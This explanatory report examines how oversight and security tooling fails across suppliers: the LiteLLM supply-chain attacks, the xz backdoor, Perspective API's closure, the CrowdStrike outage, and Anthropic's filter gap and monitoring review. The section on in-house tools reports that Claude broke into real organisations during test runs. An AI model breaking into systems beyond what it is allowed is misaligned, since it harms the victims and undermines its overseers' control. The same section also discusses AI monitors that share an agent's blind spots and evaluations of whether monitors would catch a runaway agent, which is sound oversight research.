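LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy as a security check. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain that, as the company understands it, the build system fetched a malicious copy of Trivy because the version wasn't pinned, and that every build step shared one environment, which held the long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* says the exact route to the credentials remained unconfirmed.

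Callum McMahon, a researcher at the company FutureSearch, discovered the malicious code by accident while testing a code editor plug-in that installed LiteLLM as an indirect dependency. A bug in the malicious code started runaway processes, and the resulting crash led to an investigation. Trend Micro thinks that without the bug, the code could have run unnoticed for days or weeks.

Accounts differ on how long the two versions were available and how many people downloaded them. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives much higher figures than the first accounts did.

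| Source | Time available | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | No figure |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | Over 119,000 |
| Trend Micro | About 3 hours | No figure |

The gap between the two download counts comes mainly from their different durations, since the implied rates are fairly similar, at about 1,020 a minute for FutureSearch and 780 for PyPI. PyPI's figures are probably the most reliable, because it runs the registry and quarantined the files itself. G DATA's *LiteLLM in the crosshairs* (2026) suggests, implausibly, that hundreds of thousands of systems may have downloaded the files in around 40 minutes. People normally install LiteLLM only about 1,700 times a minute, or 68,000 times in 40 minutes, counting all versions.

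The number of downloads may overstate the number of victims, since one company's automated systems may fetch the same package hundreds of times a day. How long the compromised files were available matters more to a user deciding which machines to inspect. Anyone who checked only installations from the first 40 minutes could have missed an infected machine. LiteLLM told users to check everything installed between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC, by which time PyPI had deleted the files.

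### Cleaning up

Affected users had to do more than delete the bad version. LiteLLM told them to treat every credential on the machine as stolen and replace it, including cloud keys and database passwords. They also had to look for files the malicious code had left behind and search their build records for other copies of the bad version.

The insurer would have to issue new keys for each model provider and update every program that used the old ones. Its claims assistant might be unavailable during part of this work. If the insurer missed even one key, the attackers could still have access, as Aqua had found a few weeks earlier.

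Some users had LiteLLM only because other software they used depended on it. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages that did, according to *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026). They included MLflow and Arize Phoenix, which developers use to record and evaluate what AI applications do. Both projects moved to exclude the malicious versions the same day.

None of these accounts reports that the attackers changed a content check or a log. But a company whose gateway had run the malicious code couldn't rule this out from logs on the same machine, because the attackers could have edited them. It would need a copy of the logs stored elsewhere, protected by credentials that weren't on the gateway.

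### A new release process and a second compromise

LiteLLM stopped all releases, replaced its credentials and brought in Mandiant, Google's security investigators. On 30 March it published a clean version, 1.83.0, from a rebuilt release system. Dholakia describes the main changes in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*. Security scans now run in an isolated environment, a separate repository handles releases, and the company no longer uses long-lived credentials to publish on PyPI. LiteLLM also began signing its Docker images, which are packaged copies of the gateway with everything it needs to run, so users could verify where an image came from.

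These changes addressed the weaknesses that had let the attackers in, but on 21 October LiteLLM's own release system published another malicious version, 1.107.0. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces it to a mistake in May, when a file in a public repository exposed an internal tool's master key. The company quickly removed the file and noted that it had to revoke the key, but nobody did. In October an attacker used the key to take over the account that owned all of LiteLLM's repositories, and then obtained the credentials of two engineers.

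LiteLLM normally required approval for a release from a special account tied to a physical device in its office. That week the company was publishing fixes more often than usual, so it had relaxed the rule to let any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen identity to start the release and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang point out that someone with the owner's access could have removed the rule anyway. Keeping the rule might still have helped, since removing it would have left a more obvious trace.

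The second attack was also harder for users to detect. In March, neither malicious version had a matching release on GitHub, and a careful user could have noticed that. In October, LiteLLM's own system built and signed the malicious version. The signature correctly showed that the release came from that system, but not that an attacker controlled the system.

The company learned of the release about 80 minutes after it appeared, shortly before 6 a.m. in California. PyPI blocked it within half an hour, but the Docker images stayed up for almost another hour while LiteLLM tried to wake the people who could remove them. At least ten employees signed the company's incident and security posts in 2026, so it probably isn't a very small supplier. A two-person team could easily have taken until the next working day to respond.

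Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the security company Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads. Speed mattered because, within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attackers were testing stolen cloud accounts to see which AI models they could run at the victims' expense. By 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

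### Pressure on the maintainer of xz Utils

LiteLLM relaxed its release rule because of an ordinary rush of work. In an earlier case, attackers appear to have created the pressure themselves. Their target was xz Utils, a set of file-compression programs that most versions of Linux include. Lasse Collin maintained it almost alone and without pay.

In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful changes. The next year, other accounts complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and urged Collin to add another maintainer. Investigators suspect these accounts were part of the same operation as Jia Tan. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do and reminded the critics that xz Utils was an unpaid hobby. Jia Tan took on more of the work and by 2023 was publishing releases.

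In February 2024, releases of the compression software XZ Utils began to include a hidden way into the computers that ran them. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, made it public on 29 March, after investigating why remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. The malicious versions had been available for nearly five weeks.

Before Jia Tan's arrival, a customer worried about Collin's workload would probably have recommended a second maintainer. After years of good contributions, Jia Tan would have looked like a sensible choice. A second person with release rights protects a project if the first one leaves, but also gives attackers another way in unless each reviews what the other publishes.

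### The trade-off in version pinning

Most of the widely used versions of Linux are slow to take up new software, so they hadn't yet adopted the malicious xz releases when Freund found them. A company can get similar protection by pinning its dependencies, which means staying on fixed versions until it chooses to update.

Pinning protected several groups of LiteLLM users in March. Customers who ran the official Docker image were safe because it fixes the versions of its components. Users who had pinned version 1.82.6 or earlier and didn't upgrade on the day of the attack were also safe. FutureSearch found that people who downloaded safe versions during the attack more often used an installer that supports lock files, which record the exact versions a program should use. PyPI estimated that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations weren't pinned and fetched the newest version.

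FutureSearch found that 88% of the packages that depended on LiteLLM set no version limit that would have kept out the malicious releases. Packages have reason to avoid strict limits because two that require different versions of LiteLLM can't easily run in the same program. The final application's developers are better placed to choose the exact version, but they may not know that their application uses LiteLLM.

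A pin also has to identify the contents of a release. The attackers who compromised Trivy moved existing version labels to malicious code, so users who had chosen an old label could still receive that code. LiteLLM's Docker users faced a similar problem in October, when general labels such as "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to infected images for a time (Cornelißen, 2026, *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*). PyPI recommends lock files that include a digital fingerprint of each package, so the installer rejects any file whose contents have changed.

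Pinning also blocks security fixes. After the March attack, LiteLLM advised users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier until it had verified a later release. It later disclosed a flaw in the code that checks access keys, which affected every version from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. A company that followed the advice and then forgot about the pin would have avoided the malicious release in October, but an attacker could have exploited the older flaw.

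Pins on LiteLLM go out of date quickly. LiteLLM's *June Townhall Updates* reports 24 security fixes in four weeks. The version number rose from 1.83 at the end of March to 1.107 in late October, or about one new release line every eight or nine days. At that pace, a pin left unchanged for two months is about seven release lines behind.

A middle course is to wait a few days before installing any new release, which PyPI calls a dependency cooldown. Suppose the insurer rebuilds its gateway once a day, at a random time, with the newest version of LiteLLM. Its chance of installing malicious code would have been about 11% in March, based on PyPI's figure, and about 7% in October, when the malicious release was available on PyPI for 103 minutes. With a three-day cooldown, it would have avoided both releases. That cooldown would not have protected it from something like the xz releases, which went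 unnoticed for weeks. The March code might also have gone unnoticed that long if it had not contained a bug.

AI is making any delay in upgrading more dangerous. *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* (Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) explains that anyone can now ask a model to study a public fix and identify the flaw it repairs, so the company assumes that attacks begin as soon as a fix is released. In October it therefore gave paying customers a fix for a critical flaw three weeks before making it public. The flaw affected only those customers. The private period lasted a week longer than planned because the company struggled to reach them all and confirm that they had upgraded. Engineers also had to build and test every release twice, in the same month that the company relaxed its approval rule.

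Most companies will need one rule for ordinary updates and another for urgent fixes. Dependabot and Renovate, two popular programs that propose updates automatically, skip the cooldown for security fixes by default. But an exception for urgent fixes can let in a malicious release. Woollacott (2026), in *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*, reported advice on 15 October to patch LiteLLM immediately. A user who followed that advice six days later by installing the newest version could have received the malicious one. It is safer to install the exact version named in the security advisory, after checking its fingerprint, even if a newer one is available.

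## Failures at large suppliers

Buying oversight tools only from large companies, as a customer might do after LiteLLM's two compromises, would not prevent every failure. Large companies have engineers on duty at any hour and seldom run out of money, but their tools can still fail or be withdrawn for reasons other than a shortage of staff. Google is closing a classifier that more than 200 research papers used or studied, CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers with one update, and Anthropic left its own bioweapon filters off for some of its traffic for eleven months.

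### Perspective API

Perspective API is a hosted classifier from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. A user sends it a comment and gets back a score between 0 and 1 for toxicity, meaning how likely the comment is to drive people out of a discussion by being rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. Jigsaw launched it in 2017 and has never charged for it. The New York Times and other publishers built it into their comment sections. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026).

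Jigsaw will switch the service off on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* explains that demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen as AI has improved, and that Jigsaw wants to work on other problems. Jigsaw offers no direct help with migration. Users had at least ten months' notice, about three times as much as Neptune's customers got, but they can't keep a copy of the model because Jigsaw only gave them access to it over a network.

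Perspective began as an aid for moderators, and AI researchers later began using it as a measurement tool. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 29 to filter training text, and 50 to study online discussion. Another 83 compared it with other detectors, and 18 criticized it.

The split between these uses is approximate. One person sorted the papers by hand, mostly from short passages around each mention of Perspective. A language model given the same passages assigned the same type of use about 80% of the time. The total is probably too low, since the researchers couldn't obtain the full text of 57 papers.

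Google's size helped create this dependence. Its name made Perspective credible before anyone had validated the tool for research. Jigsaw also answered requests in a tenth of a second and raised users' quotas for free, which few small companies could have afforded. Once the main benchmarks used Perspective, other researchers needed it to get comparable results.

### Retraining without version numbers

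Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time because slurs and coded insults change. But it published no version numbers or changelog, and users couldn't request an older version. It announced updates only in an online group, where it said it could not announce every one.

Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effect in a 2023 study that Hartmann and colleagues cite. They used a later version of Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark of sentence openings that researchers give to a language model to see whether it continues them offensively. Although the text was the same, the number of openings labelled toxic fell by 49%, from roughly 20,000 to roughly 10,000. The new total includes 232 openings that had not been labelled toxic before.

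The rescoring also changed the order of the 37 models in the toxicity test of HELM, a widely used collection of benchmarks. Rescoring can affect some models more than others, and so change their order, if the new version gives lower toxicity scores to the kind of text that some models write, or if the benchmark's operators had scored different models at different times.

Suppose a developer tested a model in 2021 and Perspective marked 4% of its answers as toxic. In 2023 the developer tests the successor, gets 3%, and reports an improvement. But if Perspective's classifier was retrained between the tests and the new version would have marked only 2% of the old model's answers, the successor is worse. The developer could have found this by saving the old answers and scoring both sets in the same week, which nobody will be able to do with Perspective after 31 December.

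Hartmann and colleagues published an archive of Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, which they collected between 22 May and 28 August 2026. Since Perspective doesn't disclose its version, they recorded the time of each request. Developers of new classifiers can compare their results with this archive, but it doesn't include scores from earlier versions. If Jigsaw updated the model that summer, the archive may also mix scores from more than one version.

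### One tool as filter and judge

Google and DeepMind, among others, have scored training text with Perspective and removed what it flagged. Researchers have then used Perspective to grade language models. A model trained on little flagged text will probably write little of it and so get a good grade, whether or not the flags were right.

Many of Perspective's flags were wrong. It flagged African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often, and it gave one abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 but the same insult in English 0.97. A developer who filters text with it removes harmless writing by some groups and keeps some abuse in Hindi. If the developer then grades the model with the same tool, they won't see either mistake in the grade. This is a common-cause failure, because both safeguards are the same product.

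Hartmann and colleagues derive ten requirements for a successor from these problems. The technical requirements are a citable version for every result, a clear statement of what the tool measures and where that measurement stops being applicable, and separate accuracy figures for each language. The tool should also take account of who is speaking to whom, and its score should reflect how much people agree about a comment. The governance requirements are independence from vendors and from the systems under test, open model weights and training data, a definition worked out with the communities most affected, continuous outside audits, and funding that would continue if any one funder left. They consider seven of the ten relevant to any measuring tool, so most of the list would also suit an evaluation suite for dangerous capabilities.

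None of the existing classifiers discussed meets even the two requirements for versions and a stated scope together. OpenAI's moderation service is free, like Perspective, and users access it through a "latest" label, which lets OpenAI change the model without changing the label. A research group that switched to it would accept the same arrangement from a different company. Users can download and keep the weights of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. But whoever writes the instructions for these models decides what counts as harmful, so users also have to record which version of the instructions they used.

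Hartmann and colleagues concede that they haven't tested any successor against their requirements or estimated what one would cost. A two-person project could hardly pay for annotators and auditors in the 18 languages that Perspective covers. They also acknowledge that their list of requirements mostly reflects researchers' priorities and may leave out those of moderators and of people outside the English-speaking world.

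They also admit that Jigsaw published an unusual amount about its own tool's faults. The long list of criticisms therefore doesn't show that Perspective was worse than its closed competitors. A customer who chose the supplier with the fewest known faults could easily end up with the most secretive one.

### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

Perspective's users had years to notice problems and months to leave, but CrowdStrike's customers had no warning of its failure. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that runs on customers' computers and looks for attacks. It also makes one of the outside monitors for Microsoft's Copilot Studio, although that monitor had no part in the failure.

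At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent Windows users of its Falcon software a routine content update to collect data on possible new attack techniques, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). It withdrew the update at 05:27, but the update crashed more than eight million machines, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

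CrowdStrike's program for validating content before release should have prevented this. SecurityWeek reports that the inputs this program checked didn't match the ones Falcon supplied to the component that interprets the content. When that component loaded the new file, it tried to read memory outside its permitted area, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike had no test for this case and relied on tests it had run in March when it released the file.

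CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, less time than LiteLLM's malicious release of October 2026 spent on PyPI. But the update crashed over 160 times as many machines as the release had downloads. Downloads and machines are different units, and a stolen password can do more harm than a crash. Still, a supplier with that many customers can do enormous damage before even an alert team can act.

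Recovery took much longer than withdrawing the update. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of Windows sensors were back online by the evening of 29 July, more than ten days after the update.

Sending updates out in stages limits this kind of damage. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the affected machines and waited for the results, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of eight million. The other machines would have gone without new detection rules during the wait, but an hour's delay usually does little harm. A customer can also update a few of its own machines first, if the supplier lets it delay content updates as well as new versions of the program.

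The insurer should also find out what else runs on the machines that hold its oversight tools. If its gateway, its log store and a backup monitor from another vendor all run on Windows computers that Falcon protects, an update like CrowdStrike's would stop all of them, even though CrowdStrike supplies none of them.

### Tools that developers build for themselves

An AI developer that writes its own monitor doesn't have to worry that a supplier will close or be sold. It can also inspect and fix the code. But in-house tools have few outside users who could notice problems.

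On 14 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors without its bioweapon filters over eleven months, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That is about 400,000 exchanges a day. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the disclosure, the company hadn't noticed the gap earlier. Contractors are probably less likely than the general public to want to build a weapon, but nobody had decided to rely on that lower risk in place of the filters.

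Anthropic could have found the gap on the first day by sending a test message, written to trigger the filters, through every route into its models. One engineer could automate a test like that, so a shortage of staff doesn't seem to explain why the gap lasted eleven months.

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, put this kind of coverage first among the claims that developers should have to demonstrate. They write that AI monitors are now the main oversight of agents working inside AI companies, and that developers often build them from their own models. A monitor built that way may share the blind spots of the agent it watches. They propose that independent evaluators work inside the developer and test whether its monitors cover every internal use, would detect an agent running out of control, and can be trusted. Apollo Research, the testing organisation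 that Hobbhahn leads, has announced a pilot with OpenAI.

Anthropic discovered another gap because it was preparing for outside review. In July, it searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three break-ins by Claude at real organisations, but the search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found the missing set in August while assembling material for METR. The set contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026, about three months earlier than the others.

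Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents but no others as serious. Few small suppliers could afford a search on that scale. However, Claude was reviewing Claude's behaviour, so the result is weaker evidence than a review by a different developer's model would have been.

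### What METR could confirm

An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own use of its models. It covers automated review after the fact and measures that can block an action, such as classifiers and sealed environments. Outsiders have little other information about these tools, so METR's assessment of the report is one of the few independent checks on them.

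In October 2026, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess agreed with the report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

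METR's researchers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. They could judge whether its argument held together and compare it with the public version, but they could not run the monitors, choose transcripts to inspect, or measure how often the monitors failed to raise an alert when they should have. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its own conclusions.

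Five days before the review came out, Anthropic announced better terms in *An update on independent evaluators*. It gave six METR staff access close to that of employees and gave up its veto over METR's reports, though it can still require some redactions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. That assessment is about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research and does not cover the company's monitoring.

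METR was allowed to disclose that these redactions affected its evidence. Readers therefore know that METR saw evidence they can't see, but they have to trust its judgement of it. Wider access makes it easier for METR to check an in-house monitor, but helps everyone else only indirectly.

### Comparing the kinds of supplier

The following table compares the usual position of each kind of supplier. Individual suppliers vary a great deal.

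| | Small vendor | Large vendor | In-house tool | Open-source project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing | One or two departures can stop the work | Ample, but managers can move people to other products | Ample at a large developer | Often one or two maintainers, even with hundreds of contributors |
| Commitment | Strong while the tool is its main income; a sale can end it | Weak for free or minor products | Strong while the developer needs the tool | None in the licence; depends on maintainers and funders |
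| Independence from AI developers | Good, unless a developer buys it or provides most of its income | Poor if the vendor also sells AI models | None | Often good, depending on who pays |
| Right to keep a copy | Only if the contract grants it | Rare for hosted services | Full for the developer, none for its customers | Full |
| Shared failure | Fewer customers affected, but the vendor may rely on widely shared libraries | Can affect millions of machines at once | Mostly one developer's products; the monitor may share the model's blind spots | Can affect everyone who installs the same release |

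A supplier's headcount matters a great deal to customers when its tools need constant repair. More paid engineers would have helped Inspect Evals in autumn 2025, and a team with someone on duty at night could have removed LiteLLM's malicious images sooner. But Jigsaw had enough people to label its versions, and more engineers wouldn't have obliged Google to keep Perspective open.

The right to keep and run a fixed version would have helped Perspective's users most. With copies of the model, they could have rescored old and new results with the same version after each retraining, and continued to do so after the closure. For a measurement tool, this right probably matters more than a large staff. It matters less for a monitor of live traffic, because a fixed copy misses more attacks as new ones appear. Customers of such a monitor need a supplier that has committed to maintenance and a long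 notice period, and that has more than one person able to do the work.

Independence matters most when somebody will use the result to judge the supplier or its owner. A customer has to look at its suppliers together to protect itself from shared failures. CrowdStrike, for example, already sells a monitor for AI agents and has agreed to buy Dreadnode, which makes attack tests for AI systems. A customer that used both products would soon depend on one company for its monitor and for the tests it might use to check that monitor.

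The insurer could reasonably choose a two-person supplier for its yearly tests instead of a free service from Google, if the small supplier lets it download every version. Its payment monitor also has to approve payments overnight, so for that it should probably choose a supplier with staff on duty at night.

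## What abandoned government systems show

Governments have depended on software for much longer than AI companies have, and auditors, courts and journalists have documented many of the failures. People use the word "abandoned" for three situations. An agency may cancel a system. It may keep running a system that hardly anyone still knows how to repair. Or a public service may lose its funding or staff while people still rely on it.

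Cancelling a harmful system may mean that oversight worked. A monitoring tool losing its only maintainer is a different problem, more like an old tax system whose last programmers are about to retire.

### Systems cancelled on purpose

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), by a research group called the Data Justice Lab, is the most detailed study of cancelled automated systems in public services. These systems make decisions, or help officials make them, about matters such as who may be committing benefit fraud. In 2020 the researchers asked experts in several countries for examples and searched news reports, government documents and websites. They listed 61 systems that governments or companies had paused or cancelled in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, then studied 12 cases in detail and interviewed 23 people.

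Agencies dropped 31 of the 61 systems after putting them into use, nine after a trial and three during development. The remaining 18 cases were bans or moratoriums that came before any known use, many of them on facial recognition.

The researchers recorded every reason they found for each decision, so the numbers add up to more than 61.

| Reason for pausing or cancelling | Systems | Share of the 61 |
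|---|---|---|
| Agency doubted that the system worked | 31 | 51% |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 | 43% |
| Critical media investigation | 24 | 39% |
| Legal action, including local bans | 19 | 31% |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 | 21% |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 | 20% |
| Political intervention | 8 | 13% |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 | 10% |
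| Other | 5 | 8% |
| Company withdrew the system | 3 | 5% |

Only the cases involving procurement, ownership or a company's withdrawal resemble trouble at a supplier, and there are at most nine of them. Some of these may have little to do with a supplier's weakness. For example, Clearview AI stopped offering facial recognition in Canada in response to an investigation by privacy regulators.

The study probably overstates the influence of the press and campaigners, because the researchers found many of their cases through news reports and civil society groups. Cases where an agency quietly let a contract expire would be much harder to find. The study also can't show how often governments cancel such systems, since most governments don't publish a list of the ones they use.

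Several of the cancellations ended serious harm. Australia's "robodebt" system wrongly told people they had been overpaid benefits and left them to prove otherwise. It ran for nearly four years, despite official reviews, press coverage and legal challenges. Michigan's unemployment agency used a similar system from 2013 to 2015. Oversight eventually worked in both cases, but it took far too long.

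The German state of Baden-Württemberg handled a doubtful system better. It commissioned an outside review of PRECOBS, a crime prediction program, while the police were still testing it, and then decided not to adopt the program. A study that counted every cancelled project as a failure would group this decision with robodebt.

An agency that switches off a system should keep its data and the rules behind each decision. People who were wrongly accused may need these records to clear their names or claim compensation.

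### Systems that few people can repair

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has reported on ageing government systems for years. For *Information Technology* (2025), GAO asked 24 agencies to each name the three old systems they most needed to modernise, and they named 69. GAO scored these on 16 attributes, including age, vendor support and security risk, and selected the 11 with the worst scores. The 11 averaged about 41 years old, and the oldest, at the Department of Defense, was 60.

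Eight of the 11 systems used outdated programming languages, seven had known security flaws, and four had hardware or software that no longer received support. The Treasury's two systems run on COBOL and assembly code, which fewer and fewer people can maintain. The Environmental Protection Agency has a 51-year-old system with obsolete hardware that the manufacturers no longer support. The agency can't fix some of the system's known security flaws without modernising all of it.

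The federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on IT, about 80% of it to operate and maintain existing systems. But an agency can pay to keep a system running for decades without preparing to replace it. Only three of the 11 systems had a complete modernisation plan, meaning one with milestones, a description of the work and a decision about what to do with the old system. The Defense and Energy systems had no plan at all.

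Agencies have been slow to modernise even the systems that auditors singled out. GAO named ten in 2019, and agencies had finished modernising three by February 2025. FedScoop reports that the other seven cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year to operate. Nearly a decade earlier, GAO had also asked the White House budget office to make agencies identify the systems they needed to modernise. The office had not done so, and by February 2026 Congress had not passed a law requiring it.

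The British government has a similar problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *Scores of Critical UK Government IT Systems Have Major Security Holes* cites a National Audit Office count of 228 old systems in March 2024. Officials had rated 28% of them "red", meaning that problems were likely and would do serious damage. TechRadar's *One in four UK government computer systems are running on outdated technology* reports that officials later assessed 319 systems and rated nearly a quarter of them red. The number of red-rated systems rose from about 64 to up to 80, but this may only be because officials assessed more systems.

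The assessment has become outdated too. According to Beyond The Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), the head of the British technology department told Parliament that nobody had updated the data during 2025. Some systems might have been repaired since, and others might have become outdated, so a minister who relied on the list in early 2026 could have funded a system that no longer needed the money. The department had also left many public bodies out of the assessment.

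### The Police National Computer

Britain's Police National Computer is a criminal records database that dates from 1974. It runs on an ageing Fujitsu mainframe, and 43 police forces search it more than 140 million times a year, according to The Stack.

In 2016, the Home Office proposed a replacement that would move the records to a cloud service, together with the Police National Database, a separate system that holds police intelligence. By September 2021, it expected to finish five years late. *The National Law Enforcement Data Programme* (2021), a National Audit Office report, says the estimated cost had risen by 68%, from £671 million to £1.1 billion. The later estimate also covered keeping the intelligence database running.

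Because of the delay, the old computer's maintainers had to keep it working for longer. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that their team was small and under-resourced, with several members close to retirement. Maintenance difficulties had already caused a significant loss of data in January 2021. Yet the committee also called the system "remarkably reliable", Computer Weekly reports. A manager who tracked only its availability would have had little reason to worry about who could repair it.

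Lost knowledge also makes the replacement harder to build. Its developers need to know what the old system does, including exceptions that somebody added decades ago and never wrote down. The people who maintain the old system know this best, but a small team will struggle to keep it running while helping to build the new one. In February 2026, the Home Office's *LEDS* (2026) described the replacement as a service its team was still developing.

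The intelligence database shows how badly a plan can underestimate the work of replacing old code. The Home Office had separated the database's upgrade from the main programme and hired a supplier to move it to the cloud for £35.1 million. The plan assumed that developers could reuse 80% of the existing code, but they managed only 20%, so they had to replace about four times as much as planned.

The Home Office learned of the problem in July 2024 and paused the project in June 2025. According to Beyond The Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary relating to the Police National Database* (2026), the department has ended the supplier's contract and will bring the database in-house. It expects to spend £20.3 million on repairs to keep the old system running for another five to ten years. Trying to convert a small but difficult part of the code before signing the contract might have exposed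 the mistake for far less money.

### CVE's funding scare

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme, or CVE, assigns a standard number to each publicly known software flaw. When a researcher reports a flaw in the insurer's gateway, the gateway's developers, the insurer and the makers of security scanners can use its number to be sure they mean the same one. The programme began in 1999. MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, operates it under a contract with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the programme's only federal sponsor.

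On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that funding for its vulnerability database would run out the next day. The website would stay up, but nobody would add new entries after 16 April, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). A security scanner that relied on the database would have kept finding old flaws but missed more and more of the new ones.

The number of missing entries would have grown quickly. O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, reports that the programme published more than 67,000 entries between January and mid-September 2026, or about 260 a day. At that rate, a one-month gap would leave out nearly 8,000 flaws.

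CISA extended the contract late that night. According to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025), it used an option already in the contract. CISA later insisted there had been no funding problem, only "a contract administration issue". The existing option makes that explanation plausible. But an unsigned renewal would have stopped new entries just as a lack of funding would, and users had about a day to prepare.

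The extension lasted 11 months. In January 2026 the CVE Board (2026) heard that there was "no funding cliff in March" and that plans extended well beyond that month. Two months later, CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract. Pete Allor, a board member, understood that CVE had previously competed with other projects for leftover money and now had a protected place in CISA's budget.

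Outsiders can't verify how secure the new arrangement is. MITRE has refused to show the contract to a board member who repeatedly asked for it, and a freedom-of-information request was still unanswered in March. In July another board member, Tod Beardsley, wrote for the security company runZero that CISA still pays for CVE from year to year. Both descriptions may be right, because an agency can protect a programme within its budget and still need Congress to approve that budget every year.

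Beardsley was writing about a proposed law that would permanently add CVE to CISA's legal duties. Money Congress approved for it would remain available until spent, instead of expiring at the end of the year. Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026) reports that the proposal didn't get a House vote in July. CISA sees some value in legal recognition but worries that detailed rules would make the programme harder to adapt. Beardsley warns that formal American control could also lead other countries to set up their own numbering systems.

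CISA points out that it and its parent department have kept CVE running for more than 26 years without a lapse. This good record is weaker evidence about the future than it may seem, because a programme with a 2% chance of failing at each yearly renewal would still have a 59% chance of getting through 26 of them.

The scare led other organisations to prepare for a lapse. Several people connected with CVE set up a foundation to explore other ways to run and fund it. VulnCheck, a security company, reserved blocks of CVE numbers to use if the system faltered. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs its own database of flaws, which relies on CVE numbers and so couldn't fully replace the programme.

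CVE has one strong protection against losing a single organisation. More than 530 software companies, research groups and public agencies can assign CVE numbers to flaws in their own areas. If MITRE stopped work, many people would still know how to write an entry. They would have more trouble agreeing on who should run the shared database and settle disputes, because MITRE currently makes the final decisions and the board mostly advises.

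Secure funding also doesn't keep experienced staff. *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Lindsey Cerkovnik, whose office helps oversee CVE, is leaving. Her departure comes as CISA tries to improve the quality of entries and AI tools find flaws faster than ever. A forecast that O'Flaherty cites puts the total for 2026 at 96,000.

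### The closure of 18F

CVE's sponsor renewed its contract in time, but on 1 March 2025 the US administration closed 18F and dismissed its roughly 90 employees. 18F was a team inside the General Services Administration that had built software for other federal agencies since 2014. Former staff wrote in an open letter that they had lost access to their computers and had no chance to hand over their work properly.

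Login.gov and cloud.gov, two of the best-known products to grow out of 18F's work, survived because they no longer depended on the team. Login.gov lets people use one account for many government services, and cloud.gov hosts agencies' software. By 2025 each had its own staff elsewhere in the administration.

Agencies in the middle of a project with 18F were worse off. The team had developed much of its code in public, so agencies could often keep a copy, but they lost the people who could explain it. An agency that had treated 18F as an outside contractor, rather than assigning one of its own engineers to work alongside the team, might have had no one to continue the work.

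### Public oversight of AI

No one seems to have studied public AI registers or testing programmes that have lapsed, and few individual cases are well documented. This doesn't mean lapses are rare, since many of these programmes are only a few years old and nobody has to announce that a register is out of date.

A register is a public list of the automated systems a government uses, with details such as their purpose and the data they use. Redden and colleagues noted in 2022 that Amsterdam, Helsinki and New York had registers and that France was preparing one. Britain had launched a standard for describing such systems in November 2021. The researchers recommended that all levels of government contribute to registers and update them continually, with a specific official or task force responsible.

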